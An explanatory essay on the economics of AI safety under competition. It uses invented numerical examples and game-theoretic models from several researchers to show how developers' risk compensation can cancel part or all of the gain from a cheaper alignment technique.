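# Does cheaper safety technology lower risk when AI developers compete?

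## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety research tries to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe, which in this field usually means a disaster that would affect everyone, such as people losing control of a very capable system. Much of this research tries to make safety cheaper, meaning that a company gives up less money, time or performance when it builds the safe version of a system. Cheaper safety may reduce the danger, but the companies that receive a new technique compete with one another, and a company can use the savings to pursue speed or power instead. Economists and political scientists study that choice with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do, and their models predict different outcomes.

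Modeling Cooperation, a group that models AI competition, imagines that researchers make a breakthrough that lets companies align many AI systems, though not all, with relatively little loss of performance. (To align a system is to make it act according to human values.) In this scenario, the researchers tell every relevant company and government, but some years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The group asks why the risk did not fall.

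In the puzzle, the technique works and everyone knows how to use it, so the explanation must lie in the decisions companies made once they had it. Modeling Cooperation wrote the puzzle to introduce a web app, built with the political scientist Robert Trager, that lets users change the assumptions of a model of AI competition and see the effect on risk. The app appeared in December 2022 among the *Political Science and International Relations* publications of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

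The puzzle became less hypothetical in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) asked for capabilities to advance slowly enough that risk prevention could keep up. On 12 September, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies then endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The same companies still guard their advantages. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that an outside evaluator had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

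### What safety costs a developer

The *alignment tax*, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up by making a system safe. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this vocabulary developed, includes money, extra developer time and computing power, and lost performance. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

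A company could sell either of two versions of an AI programming agent. One stops for a person's approval before it changes anything outside its own folder, and finishes 80 jobs a day. The other never stops for approval and finishes 100. The tax is 20 jobs a day, plus whatever the company spent on building the approval step. If the careful version also finished 100 jobs and cost nothing extra to build, there would be no tax and no reason to sell the careless one. At the opposite extreme, a system might lose all its usefulness if aligned, leaving the company to choose between an unaligned system and none. According to LessWrong, the tax probably falls between those extremes.

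Some writers use the term only for lost capability, but time deserves separate attention because the effect of a delay depends on who else is in the market. A developer with no rivals loses three months of sales if it spends three more months testing, while one with a rival close behind may lose first place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the tax as a burden of computing and time that slows a developer down in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. The paper also points out that the worst result of safety testing in ordinary product development is usually a late launch or a lost investment, whereas in the AI race, safety work helps determine whether winning has any value or ends in ruin.

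Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing. "Cheaper safety technology" refers to reducing the tax. The two are linked because the amount one developer will accept may well depend on how much its rivals are accepting.

A tax compares one safe system with one unsafe system, but a developer usually has many designs to choose from. The *safety-performance tradeoff* covers the whole range by giving the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety with present knowledge. Modeling Cooperation likens it to risk and return in the stock market, where an investor who accepts more risk can expect a higher return if things go well. Likewise, a riskier AI system brings its developer a larger benefit only if no disaster occurs.

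A driver on a wet mountain road faces the same kind of tradeoff. Driving faster means arriving sooner but raises the chance of leaving the road. Better tyres make every speed safer. The driver can then keep to the old speed with less danger or go faster with the old danger, and the tyres alone don't determine which the driver will choose.

The invented numbers in the table illustrate the best performance an AI developer can reach at each of five levels of risk, before and after a safety breakthrough.

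| Chance of catastrophe | Best performance before | Best performance after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 105 |
| 15% | 96 | 108 |
| 20% | 100 | 110 |
| 25% | 103 | 111 |

Before the breakthrough, a developer that wanted to cut its risk from 20% to 5% had to give up 20 points of performance. Afterwards, it has to give up only 10 points for the same cut, so the tax has halved. The table doesn't show which row the developer will pick. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* frames that decision in a similar way, with usefulness in place of performance and a limit on how much of it the developer will sacrifice. This assumes that developers choose safety measures by how much safety each one adds relative to the usefulness it sacrifices, though Redwood Research concedes that they don't always choose this way.

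### Rivals and bystanders

Each developer picks its row at the same time as its rivals. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. For example, when everyone in a football crowd is standing, nobody sees better than if all had stayed seated, and everyone's legs hurt, but anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. The standing crowd is in equilibrium, even though everyone in it would prefer that they all sat.

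Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of AI competition in which each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. They then search numerically for an equilibrium, a set of spending choices that no developer would want to change given what the others are doing. An equilibrium follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast, and it need not be good for anyone. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of another such model, describes competition between AI firms as a collective-action problem in which each firm might prefer a slower and safer race, but competitive pressure makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

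Competition does not necessarily make things worse. Legal liability, coordination between firms and customers' demand for reliable products can all change the outcome, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

*Equilibrium risk* is the probability of catastrophe once every developer has adjusted to the technology and to its rivals. It can differ from the risk of any single system. If two developers each deploy a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If only the winner of the race deploys, the chance is 10%.

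An equilibrium can be worse than its members would like partly because of *externalities*, which are harms that fall on someone other than the person who decides. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money, and the town downstream loses its fish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe that starts at any one AI company and destroys what all of them stood to gain. With three equal companies, each considers only its own loss, which is a third of the total. Gan calls the part of the danger that each company ignores the *hazard externality*.

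A catastrophe would also harm people outside the industry. Their losses do not enter the companies' payoffs in Gan's model, so even three companies acting as one would ignore them. A developer still gives the danger some weight, because a catastrophe would ruin it along with everyone else, but it gives the danger too little.

Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over time. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe during that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Halving the monthly hazard lowers the probability over the same year to about 6%.

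Gan also separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and builds up every month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and builds up with every gain in capability. Slowing down therefore has mixed effects on risk. It gives safety researchers more time before each step, but the developer also spends more months exposed to state hazard at each level of capability.

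### What a breakthrough changes

Discussions of safety research easily confuse the risk of a given system with the risk of the systems that developers choose to build. In the table, a system with a performance of 100 has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before the breakthrough and a 5% chance after it. This fall of 15 percentage points is the *direct effect*, which is the change in risk if everyone keeps building the same systems as before. A laboratory test that applies a new technique to one model and counts the failures measures something close to this effect.

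The *behavioural effect* is the further change in risk that comes from developers' response, and it can raise or lower risk. People often buy more of a thing when its price falls, so a developer might respond to cheaper safety by choosing to be safer than the direct effect alone would make it. Or it might move down the table towards higher performance. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called *risk compensation*. Modeling Cooperation gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as familiar examples, and adds that AI developers have a motive cyclists lack, since extra risk can help a company beat its rivals. A developer with no rivals might also compensate, though.

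The change in equilibrium risk is the sum of the two effects. Suppose we measure the risk of the developers' systems, and all developers start at a performance of 100 and a risk of 20%. Four outcomes are then possible.

- **Full gain.** Developers stay at 100, and risk falls to 5%. If they use some of the saving to buy still more safety, it falls further.
- **Partial gain.** They move up to 108, where the risk is 15%. The direct effect took away 15 points of risk and the response put back 10.
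- **No gain.** They move up to 110, and risk is 20% again. This is the puzzle's ending.
- **Loss.** They push on to 111, and risk rises to 25%. The response has more than cancelled the direct effect, and the world is in greater danger than if nobody had made the breakthrough.

Nothing in the arithmetic favours one outcome over another. That depends on what developers want and on what their rivals do.

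Welfare, the overall balance of benefits and harms to everyone, is a separate matter again. It can rise when risk does not fall. Count each point of performance as one unit of benefit to the public, received only if no catastrophe occurs. Where there is no gain in safety, the chance of catastrophe is 20% both before and after, but the expected benefit rises from 80 units to 88, because the systems are better. People are better off on average and no safer. (If performance served only to take customers from a rival, and did nothing for the customers, even this benefit would disappear.)

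If a catastrophe does harm beyond wiping out the benefits, the verdict depends on how large that further harm is. The expected benefit rises from 80 units to 83.25, a gain of 3.25, while the chance of catastrophe rises by 5 percentage points. The trade is worth making only if the further harm is less than 65 units (3.25 divided by 0.05). A single successful system does more good than that in the example, and few people who worry about losing control of AI would put the harm so low.

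## The case that cheaper safety lowers risk

On the simplest view, developers will use more safety technology if it gets cheaper, and risk will fall. No developer wants to cause a catastrophe, and on this view they don't build safer systems mainly because of what they would have to give up. If researchers reduce that sacrifice, developers can take precautions they used to skip.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

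*AI alignment landscape* (Paul Christiano, 2019) presents the main slide of a talk that sets out the reasoning. The slide divides the work of making AI go well into making systems competent, aligning them, and coping with their effects on society. The researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment that the alignment tax applies only to aligning them. Christiano calls a system aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. The tax therefore covers giving a system the right aim, but not making it good at its job.

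Someone might persuade a single company to accept the tax by convincing it that the danger is real, or several companies might agree to accept the tax together so that none loses ground to the others. Researchers can also try to reduce the tax in two ways, according to LessWrong. They can improve the kinds of AI that are easy to align until these can compete with other kinds. Christiano's example was AI whose beliefs people can read and interpret, as opposed to a system that nobody fully understands. Or they can take the methods companies already use and look for an aligned version that performs almost as well.

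When the alignment tax is smaller, companies don't have to be willing to sacrifice as much performance to build aligned systems. Suppose three companies would give up at most 3%, 8% and 15% of their systems' performance for alignment. If the tax is 10%, only the third company builds the aligned version. At 5%, two of them do, and at 2%, all three do, though none has become more willing to sacrifice performance. If a single unaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the least willing company matters most, and it is also the least likely to be persuaded.

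Christiano had estimated how small the tax needs to be in an earlier essay, Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. Christiano thought society had a good chance of coping if safe systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but probably could not cope with a tenfold gap. A large gap is harder to cope with because people who use the more productive systems can reinvest what they earn, so their share of the world's resources compounds. Christiano calculated that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply their relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. Even a handful of reckless users would soon have a great deal of influence, and only very strict controls could stop them.

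Much weaker forces can make up for an efficiency gap of 10%. Engineers tend to prefer projects they think are good for people, which makes hiring a little harder for unsafe projects, and a regulator would need to add only a small further burden. Christiano therefore saw the most value in research that raises the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% of that of unsafe ones. Going from 1% to 10% would help much less, because society would probably fail to make up for either gap (unless one careful project were so far ahead that it could be slow and still keep its lead). These thresholds are one researcher's guesses, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that small gaps are much easier to make up for than large ones.

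Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to a company in the race. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that a leading developer can reduce risk by inventing safety measures cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt. A company that chooses its measures well, Karnofsky said, can get "very big safety benefits" for a very small tax. Karnofsky also rejects the idea that all the companies want to slow down but feel forced to race. If some are going fast by choice, few will accept a large tax, and a small one may be the only kind they all accept. The argument also justifies Anthropic's staying in the race, which is a reason to want evidence that its competitors copy what it invents.

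### What a fixed budget buys

Redwood Research uses the term *safety budget* for the most usefulness a developer will give up for safety. People who want to lower risk can try to enlarge this budget, or they can develop better techniques that reduce risk more for the same loss of usefulness.

Suppose a developer will give up 10 units of usefulness for safety, and each unit of safety requires giving up 5, so the developer gets 2 units of safety. Researchers then find a technique that reduces the loss to 2 per unit, and giving up the same 10 units of usefulness yields 5 units of safety. Suppose also that a system with no precautions has a 32% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each unit of safety halves that chance. The technique then lowers the risk from 8% to 1%, and the system is as useful as before. Without the technique, anyone who wanted to reach 1% would have had to persuade the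 developer to give up 25 units of usefulness instead of 10.

This arithmetic fits what Redwood Research calls *limited political will*. The developer cares less about catastrophe than the people urging caution, perhaps because it thinks the danger is smaller or gives more weight to profit. But those people have some leverage over it. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit. The developer will then make concessions up to a certain total cost, and if the employees choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that give the most safety for that cost.

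The budget is likely to hold steady in a negotiation like this. If losing the employees would make the company 10 units less useful, it will give up as many as 10 units of usefulness to keep them, however much safety each unit provides. A new safety technique doesn't make the employees easier to replace, so as long as they still want more safety, they can get the company to give up the same 10 units, which now provide more safety than before.

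Employees can also try to raise the limit on what the company will spend on safety. If the company shares their values but underestimates the danger, good evidence may convince it to spend more. Redwood Research says the company would be grateful for the information. The model works less well when the pressure comes from outsiders who judge safety differently, because the company then adopts whatever safety measures satisfy them.

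An earlier essay by the same author, *Ten people on the inside*, describes a company that says it cares about safety but does little about it, and where ten employees are really worried about a catastrophe from misaligned AI. These employees may have no hope of delaying a product, so they are limited to precautions that require little from the company. Making a precaution less demanding could therefore decide whether it happens at all. Redwood Research still thinks it reasonably likely that small groups using such precautions will be an important source of safety, but it has become less attached to this strategy and relatively keener on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

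### A developer that weighs both dangers

Redwood Research also considers a *rushed reasonable developer*, which has the same values and beliefs as the people urging caution but can't take as long as it would like. It might have a rival a year behind and believe that letting the rival catch up would be disastrous. The developer could face a catastrophe from its own system if it acts or from somebody else's if it waits.

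In the invented example below, such a developer decides how many months to test its system before using it. The numbers show how many of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe, first with an old testing technique and then with a better one.

| Months of testing | Caused by a rival | Caused by own system (old technique) | Total (old) | Caused by own system (new technique) | Total (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
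| 0 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 5 | 16 |

With the old technique, the developer does best to test for two months, which leaves 15 futures that end in catastrophe. A third month would prevent one catastrophe from its own system but allow four more from its rival, so persuading the developer to test for that extra month would raise the total to 18.

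Redwood Research recommended both better safety techniques and larger safety budgets. A reader objected in the comments that only better techniques help a developer that already gives the right weight to the risks of acting and of not acting. Such a developer is already spending the right amount on safety, so pushing it to spend more would do harm.

The new technique in the table lowers the total from 15 to 12 catastrophes in 100 futures because it lets the developer test for one month instead of two. The developer's own system is as dangerous as before, still causing 8 catastrophes, and all of the improvement comes from giving the rival less time. Someone who measured only the developer's own system would miss that improvement.

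For this developer, cheaper safety lowers the total risk even though the budget shrinks. Testing for two months would have brought the total down to 13, and the developer drops the second month only because that lowers the total further. But the figures in the table are for a rival that carries on as before. If the rival adopted the same technique, it might also cut its testing, and the second column would change.

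The reader accepted that real AI companies are not perfectly reasonable and that they create more danger by acting than by holding back. If they gave a little more weight to avoiding catastrophes of every kind, most of the improvement would come from making their own systems safer, so it makes sense to campaign for larger safety budgets today. But a company might one day be too reluctant to hand over work to AI systems, and people who worry about catastrophe might then want it to accept more risk from its own systems to reduce the risk from elsewhere.

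### Whether the budget stays fixed

If a less reasonable developer cuts its safety budget, the cut may not serve anyone else's safety. In the earlier example, the price of a unit of safety fell from 5 to 2 while the budget stayed at 10. The table shows what happens if the developer changes its budget after the price falls.

| Budget after the price falls | Units of safety bought | Chance of catastrophe |
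|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1% |
| 6 | 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% |

At a budget of 4, the developer has kept the whole saving for itself, and the risk is the same 8% as before the discovery. Below 4, the risk is higher than before. The price fell by 60%, so the developer still buys more safety, and lowers the risk, as long as it cuts its budget by less than 60%. The benefit gets smaller as the budget does.

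Developers might also spend more on safety if it became cheaper. Redwood Research argues that a developer spends more on safety as it becomes more capable, provided that each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. A cheaper safety technique could have a similar effect, because the developer would have a more useful system at any given level of safety and so would mind less about giving up some usefulness for more safety. Redwood Research expects the effect of greater capability to be weaker in practice, because advances spread between companies through products, hiring and hacking.

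The economist Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* shows that the effect of extra safety work depends on when a laboratory decides how capable its system will be. If the laboratory has already decided, the work has only its direct effect of lowering risk. If it decides after seeing the work, it may compensate by building a more capable system. Trammell thinks both descriptions are partly true, since people respond to one another's work but not instantly.

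The employees who threatened to quit face the same difficulty. The company was willing to give up 10 units of usefulness because they were prepared to carry out their threat. Once the new technique cuts the risk from 8% to 4% and uses up only 6 units, some of them may feel that the company has done enough, and the company will be glad to keep the other 4. Cheaper safety delivers its full benefit only if the employees keep asking for more and the company keeps giving up all 10 units.

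## The case that competition takes back part or all of the gain

Employees who threaten to quit can keep a company from cutting its safety budget, but a close rival gives the company a reason to spend less on safety. If both companies put the savings from a new safety technique into more powerful systems, neither may end up ahead, and the danger may be almost as great as before.

### A breakthrough that leaves risk unchanged

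In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), Trager, Bova and colleagues model how competing developers trade safety against performance. Higher performance improves a developer's chances against its rivals but makes a disaster more likely.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* draws the direct and behavioural effects of a breakthrough in this model as arrows. The direct effect points straight up, towards more safety. The behavioural effect slopes down, towards less safety and higher performance, and it can return developers to their old level of risk.

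Before a breakthrough in safety technology, each developer had stopped at the point where a little more performance was not worth the extra danger. The breakthrough makes the next step in performance less dangerous, so each developer takes it in the hope of gaining a lead. Because they all do this, none of them gains one. They have all moved to more powerful systems, and none wants to be the only one to go back.

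Modeling Cooperation names two conditions besides competition that encourage this response: some of the harm falls on people outside the company, and no regulator limits what the company may do.

The response stops at the *performance boundary*, the point beyond which a developer cannot practically gain performance by accepting more risk. A company that cares little about safety may already be there, having taken every risk that would improve its system. A safety technique then makes the system safer without leading the company to take more risk.

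Careful companies stay some distance from the boundary, and a breakthrough gives them room to advance. In one of Modeling Cooperation's graphs, total safety stays flat as alignment gets cheaper, and begins to rise only when the companies reach the boundary. A small breakthrough may therefore not improve safety by itself, even if it is one of several that eventually bring the companies to the boundary.

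Oddly, this means safety research may help most when companies are reckless. Reckless companies are still more dangerous than careful ones, but they have less room to become more dangerous when they get a better safety technique.

The result depends on where the boundary lies, and the same research might move it. A technique for making systems follow instructions more reliably could also help engineers build systems that were impossible before. The model does not include this effect. Modeling Cooperation expects that even companies at the boundary would then take some extra risk, though probably less than companies that started far from it.

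Risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only under two assumptions that Modeling Cooperation calls "quite restrictive". The improvement has to work at every level of performance, including the highest, and a particular formula has to determine who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The web app also includes cases in which risk falls, such as when a technique works less well on more powerful systems or when only the leading developer receives it.

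### An example with two developers

An example with invented numbers shows how competition can take back the whole gain. It is simpler than the model of Trager and colleagues.

Two developers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each chooses how hard to push for performance, measured by *x*. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total push, so one that pushes three times as hard as its rival has a 75% chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues use the same rule in their model, with performance in place of push.

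Each unit of push adds *h* to the probability of a catastrophe, so a developer that pushes *x* adds *hx*. A catastrophe does harm *D*, and each developer bears a share *θ* of that harm. Safety researchers lower *h*.

If the rival pushes *y*, the developer can expect to receive

P × x/(x + y) − θD × h(x + y).

The first part is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. The second is the developer's share of the expected harm, including harm that the rival's system might cause. (Adding the two risks together slightly overstates the total, but the difference is negligible when both are small.)

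One more small unit of push raises the expected winnings at a rate of Py/(x + y)² and the expected harm at a rate of θDh. The developer keeps pushing until the two rates are equal. The developers are identical, so in equilibrium they push equally hard. Putting *x* in place of *y* gives P/(4x) = θDh, which rearranges to

hx = P/(4θD).

The left side is the risk that each developer adds. Because *h* does not appear on the right side, developers add the same risk no matter how much safer the researchers make each unit of push.

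Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each developer's share of the harm, θD, is 10. Each developer then adds a risk of 1/40, or 2.5%, and together they add about 5%. When *h* is 0.1, each pushes 0.25. When a breakthrough halves *h* to 0.05, each pushes 0.5, so the added risk stays the same.

If both developers kept pushing 0.25 after the breakthrough, each would add only 1.25%, and the world would get the full benefit. But the first developer's best choice is now about 0.46. The second's best response is then about 0.5, and the first follows. Most of the first developer's increase comes before its rival has done anything, so it is not just a reaction to the rival speeding up.

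The cancellation is exact because the odds of winning depend only on how hard each developer pushes relative to its rival. A developer that accepts a 3% risk when its rival accepts 1% wins three times out of four, whatever the value of *h*. In effect, each developer chooses how much risk to accept for a better chance at the prize, and the breakthrough does not change that tradeoff. The value of *h* determines only how powerful a system the developer gets for the risk it accepts.

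The developers gain nothing either. Each wins the prize half the time, which is worth 0.5, and bears an expected harm of 10 × 5%, which is also 0.5. Each developer's expected payoff is therefore zero, as it was before the breakthrough, although its system is now twice as powerful. A developer that dropped out would do worse, because it would give up its chance at the prize and still bear an expected harm of 0.25 from its rival's system.

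Suppose now that no developer can push beyond 1, because there is a performance boundary.

| Risk per unit of push (h) | Push by each developer | Risk added by each | Total risk, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.0125 | 1 | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 2% |

Researchers can cut the risk per unit of push from 0.1 to 0.025 without changing the total risk. Below 0.025, any further improvement lowers the total risk by its full amount. Someone who judged safety research by its results up to that point would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

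A more reckless pair of developers would benefit at once. If θD were 1 instead of 10, each would want to push 2.5 when *h* was 0.1 but could push only 1, which would add a risk of 10%. Halving *h* would cut that to 5%. The careful pair got no benefit from the breakthrough, but the reckless pair would still add twice as much risk.

The boundary is unlikely to be so sharp in practice. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell points out that making aeroplanes 1% safer would probably make pilots a little more careless, but not 1% more. As a developer approaches the highest performance it could want, further gains are worth less to it, so it uses less of each safety improvement to increase performance. Risk in the table would then shift gradually from staying flat to falling, and extra risk-taking would offset a little of the benefit of even the best safety techniques.

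How much this matters for AI depends on whether companies are holding back. A commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that they were, and thought the world might run at nearly full speed until AI either succeeded or caused a disaster. Safety work would then be "purely good in the straightforward way", since companies would have no caution left to relax. Trammell agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance they would show more in future. If more capable systems frighten companies into caution, they might later find it easier than they do now to trade the gains from a safety breakthrough for performance.

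### How quickly extra performance loses its value

In the two-developer example, the developers' response cancels the gain exactly, but other assumptions make the response smaller or larger. The important one is how quickly extra push loses its value as a developer gets more of it.

Suppose a single developer's benefit from one more unit of push is proportional to *x*^(−*c*), where *x* is the amount of push and *c* measures how fast the benefit falls. Doubling the push cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter if *c* is 2, to half if *c* is 1, and to 71% if *c* is 0.5.

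As before, one more unit of push costs the developer θDh in expected harm. Measuring benefits in suitable units, it stops where x^(−c) = θDh. Its push is therefore proportional to h^(−1/c), and multiplying by *h* gives the risk:

hx is proportional to h^(1 − 1/c).

The table shows what happens when researchers halve *h*, provided that the developer is not at a performance boundary.

| How fast the benefit falls (c) | Change in push | Change in risk |
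|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | None |
| 0.5 | Quadruples | Doubles |

Halving *h* makes each unit of push half as dangerous, so the developer pushes harder until the benefit of another unit has also halved. If that benefit falls quickly, the developer doesn't have to push much harder. When *c* is 2, for example, it pushes 41% harder, and the risk falls by 29% instead of the 50% it would have fallen if push had stayed the same. If the benefit falls slowly, the developer increases its push much more.

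A company that sells software for sorting post might eventually have software that makes almost no mistakes. More capable software would then add little, and *c* would be high. For a company whose system designs new medicines, every gain in capability might let the system design treatments for more diseases, which would keep *c* low.

Competition can lower *c* even for the post-sorting company. Its customers may barely notice the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% accuracy, but if they all buy the more accurate product, its seller wins the whole market. In the two-developer example, when both developers push by an amount *x*, one more unit is worth P/(4x) to each. That value halves when *x* doubles, so the contest behaves like a single developer with *c* equal to 1.

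Trammell finds the same complete cancellation with no rival at all. In the central case of *Notes on risk compensation*, a laboratory's benefit is proportional to the capability *C* of its system, and it loses everything in a catastrophe. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), where *S* is the amount of safety work done. The laboratory does best by setting *C* equal to *S*, so if outsiders do twice as much safety work, it builds a system twice as capable. The probability of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%, in both cases. (The 37% follows from the formula Trammell chose and is not an estimate for AI.)

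Trammell compares this laboratory to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If carrots become cheaper, a shopper with certain tastes buys more carrots and the same number of potatoes. Carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. Under this formula, safety work makes capability easier to obtain, rather than survival as one might expect, so the laboratory chooses more capability and its chance of survival stays the same.

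A developer might instead spend some of the savings on more safety, if capability without safety were worth little to it. The argument that competition cancels the whole gain therefore depends on a particular balance between what the developer gains from capability and what it loses from danger. Neither Trammell nor Trager and colleagues estimate that balance from the behaviour of AI companies, and a value of *c* somewhat above 1 would preserve part of the gain.

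The effect of a cheaper resource depends on a similar comparison when the resource is useful for both safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between the two. When identical developers pay less for computing power, they can afford more of both, but better performance also makes safety harder to achieve. In one of their examples, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Cheaper computing power then makes a disaster more likely if doubling performance, with no change in safety spending, more than halves the odds of avoiding one. If doubling performance cuts those odds by less than half, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely.

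### Three companies in a race

In the two-developer example, the race is a single choice. In the model Gan published in November 2026, three companies develop AI over many months and learn about safety as they go. A better safety technique therefore changes how much extra time is worth to them.

The race takes place during a *takeoff period*, when AI speeds up its own development. This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and services for customers. At what Gan calls full speed, a company puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into services, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

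Progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. The companies' computing power doubles every six months, and AI does research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning with the same computing power. A company at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in those last three months.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later hazard. The *safety yield* is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds when that research gets 5% of the computing power. At the baseline yield, a year of research reduces the hazard at any later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A company that slows down therefore reaches each dangerous stage with more safety knowledge, but it spends longer exposed to state hazard, the danger from systems already in use.

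Gan calls the net effect the *value of a month* (*V*), the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. At full speed, *V* is 8.3% a month, meaning that the cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083 if all three companies took one month longer. The starting level is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

A racing company compares this benefit with what a delay would cost it. In equilibrium, when none of the companies is at the upper limit on research, the comparison gives

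V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a reward is worth if it arrives a month later. The *contest sensitivity*, *κ*, measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. The prize's share of the companies' total possible gain is *π*. The three companies split the rest equally if there is no catastrophe.

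Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize share of one half. At that sensitivity, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The right side of the equation is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which matches the value of a month at full speed.

If one of the three companies delays by a month on its own, it removes only its own third of the 8.3%, or about 2.75%. It also loses about 2.75% by delaying, of which 0.25% comes from receiving its rewards later and 2.5% from its lower chance of winning the prize, so it has no reason to go faster or slower. All three companies could be much safer if one rule slowed them together, because none would lose ground to the others.

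If a month of delay becomes less valuable, it no longer makes up for the lower chance of winning, so each company puts more into capability research. At the baseline yield, speeding up raises the value of a month of delay, because the companies learn less before they reach the dangerous stages. They keep speeding up until that value is back at 8.3%.

### What the race does to faster safety learning

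Gan changes the safety yield and holds the prize, the contest and the underlying dangers constant. The table compares the risk if companies ignored the change with the risk after they adjust to it.

| Safety yield (baseline = 1) | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share companies choose | Risk after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
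| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

If the yield rose by a quarter and the companies changed nothing, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and by Gan's formula for arrival dates, the takeoff period shortens by about a month. The risk therefore falls only to 66%, so competition cancels about 3 of the 12 percentage points. Across the three higher yields, it cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

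In this race, making knowledge easier to produce still makes everyone safer, and most of the benefit remains. Doubling the yield lowers the risk from 75% to 44%, even though the companies race as hard as the model allows. They can put at most 95% of their computing power into capability research because 5% is set aside for safety, and this limit has the same effect as a performance boundary.

The companies lose less of the gain than the two developers did because a higher yield has two opposing effects on the value of waiting another month. The companies learn more each month, which is a reason to wait, but they also know more already, so less danger remains to be removed. At a research share of 50%, the effects nearly cancel, and a 10% higher yield lowers the value of another month by only 2%. In the two-developer example, halving *h* halved the expected harm from a unit of push, which gave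 the developers a much stronger reason to speed up.

Racing harder also gains companies little time. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% would delay the end of the takeoff period by only about four months. The delay is short because a company needs four times the computing power to double its pace, and a slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

A lower yield also speeds up the race. When the yield is three quarters of the baseline, the companies learn less from each month of delay, and each month they spend with a dangerous system is more dangerous because they know less about controlling it. Both effects make waiting less worthwhile. The value of a month stays below 8.3% at every research share, so the companies go as fast as they can, and the risk is 89%.

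Slowing down for more safety research gains little if the research finds nearly every fault early, because few are left to find. It also gains little if the research finds hardly any faults, especially if people remain exposed to danger in the meantime. Gan finds that when safety research teaches nothing, delay only adds to the danger, so companies wouldn't slow down for safety's sake even if they all decided together.

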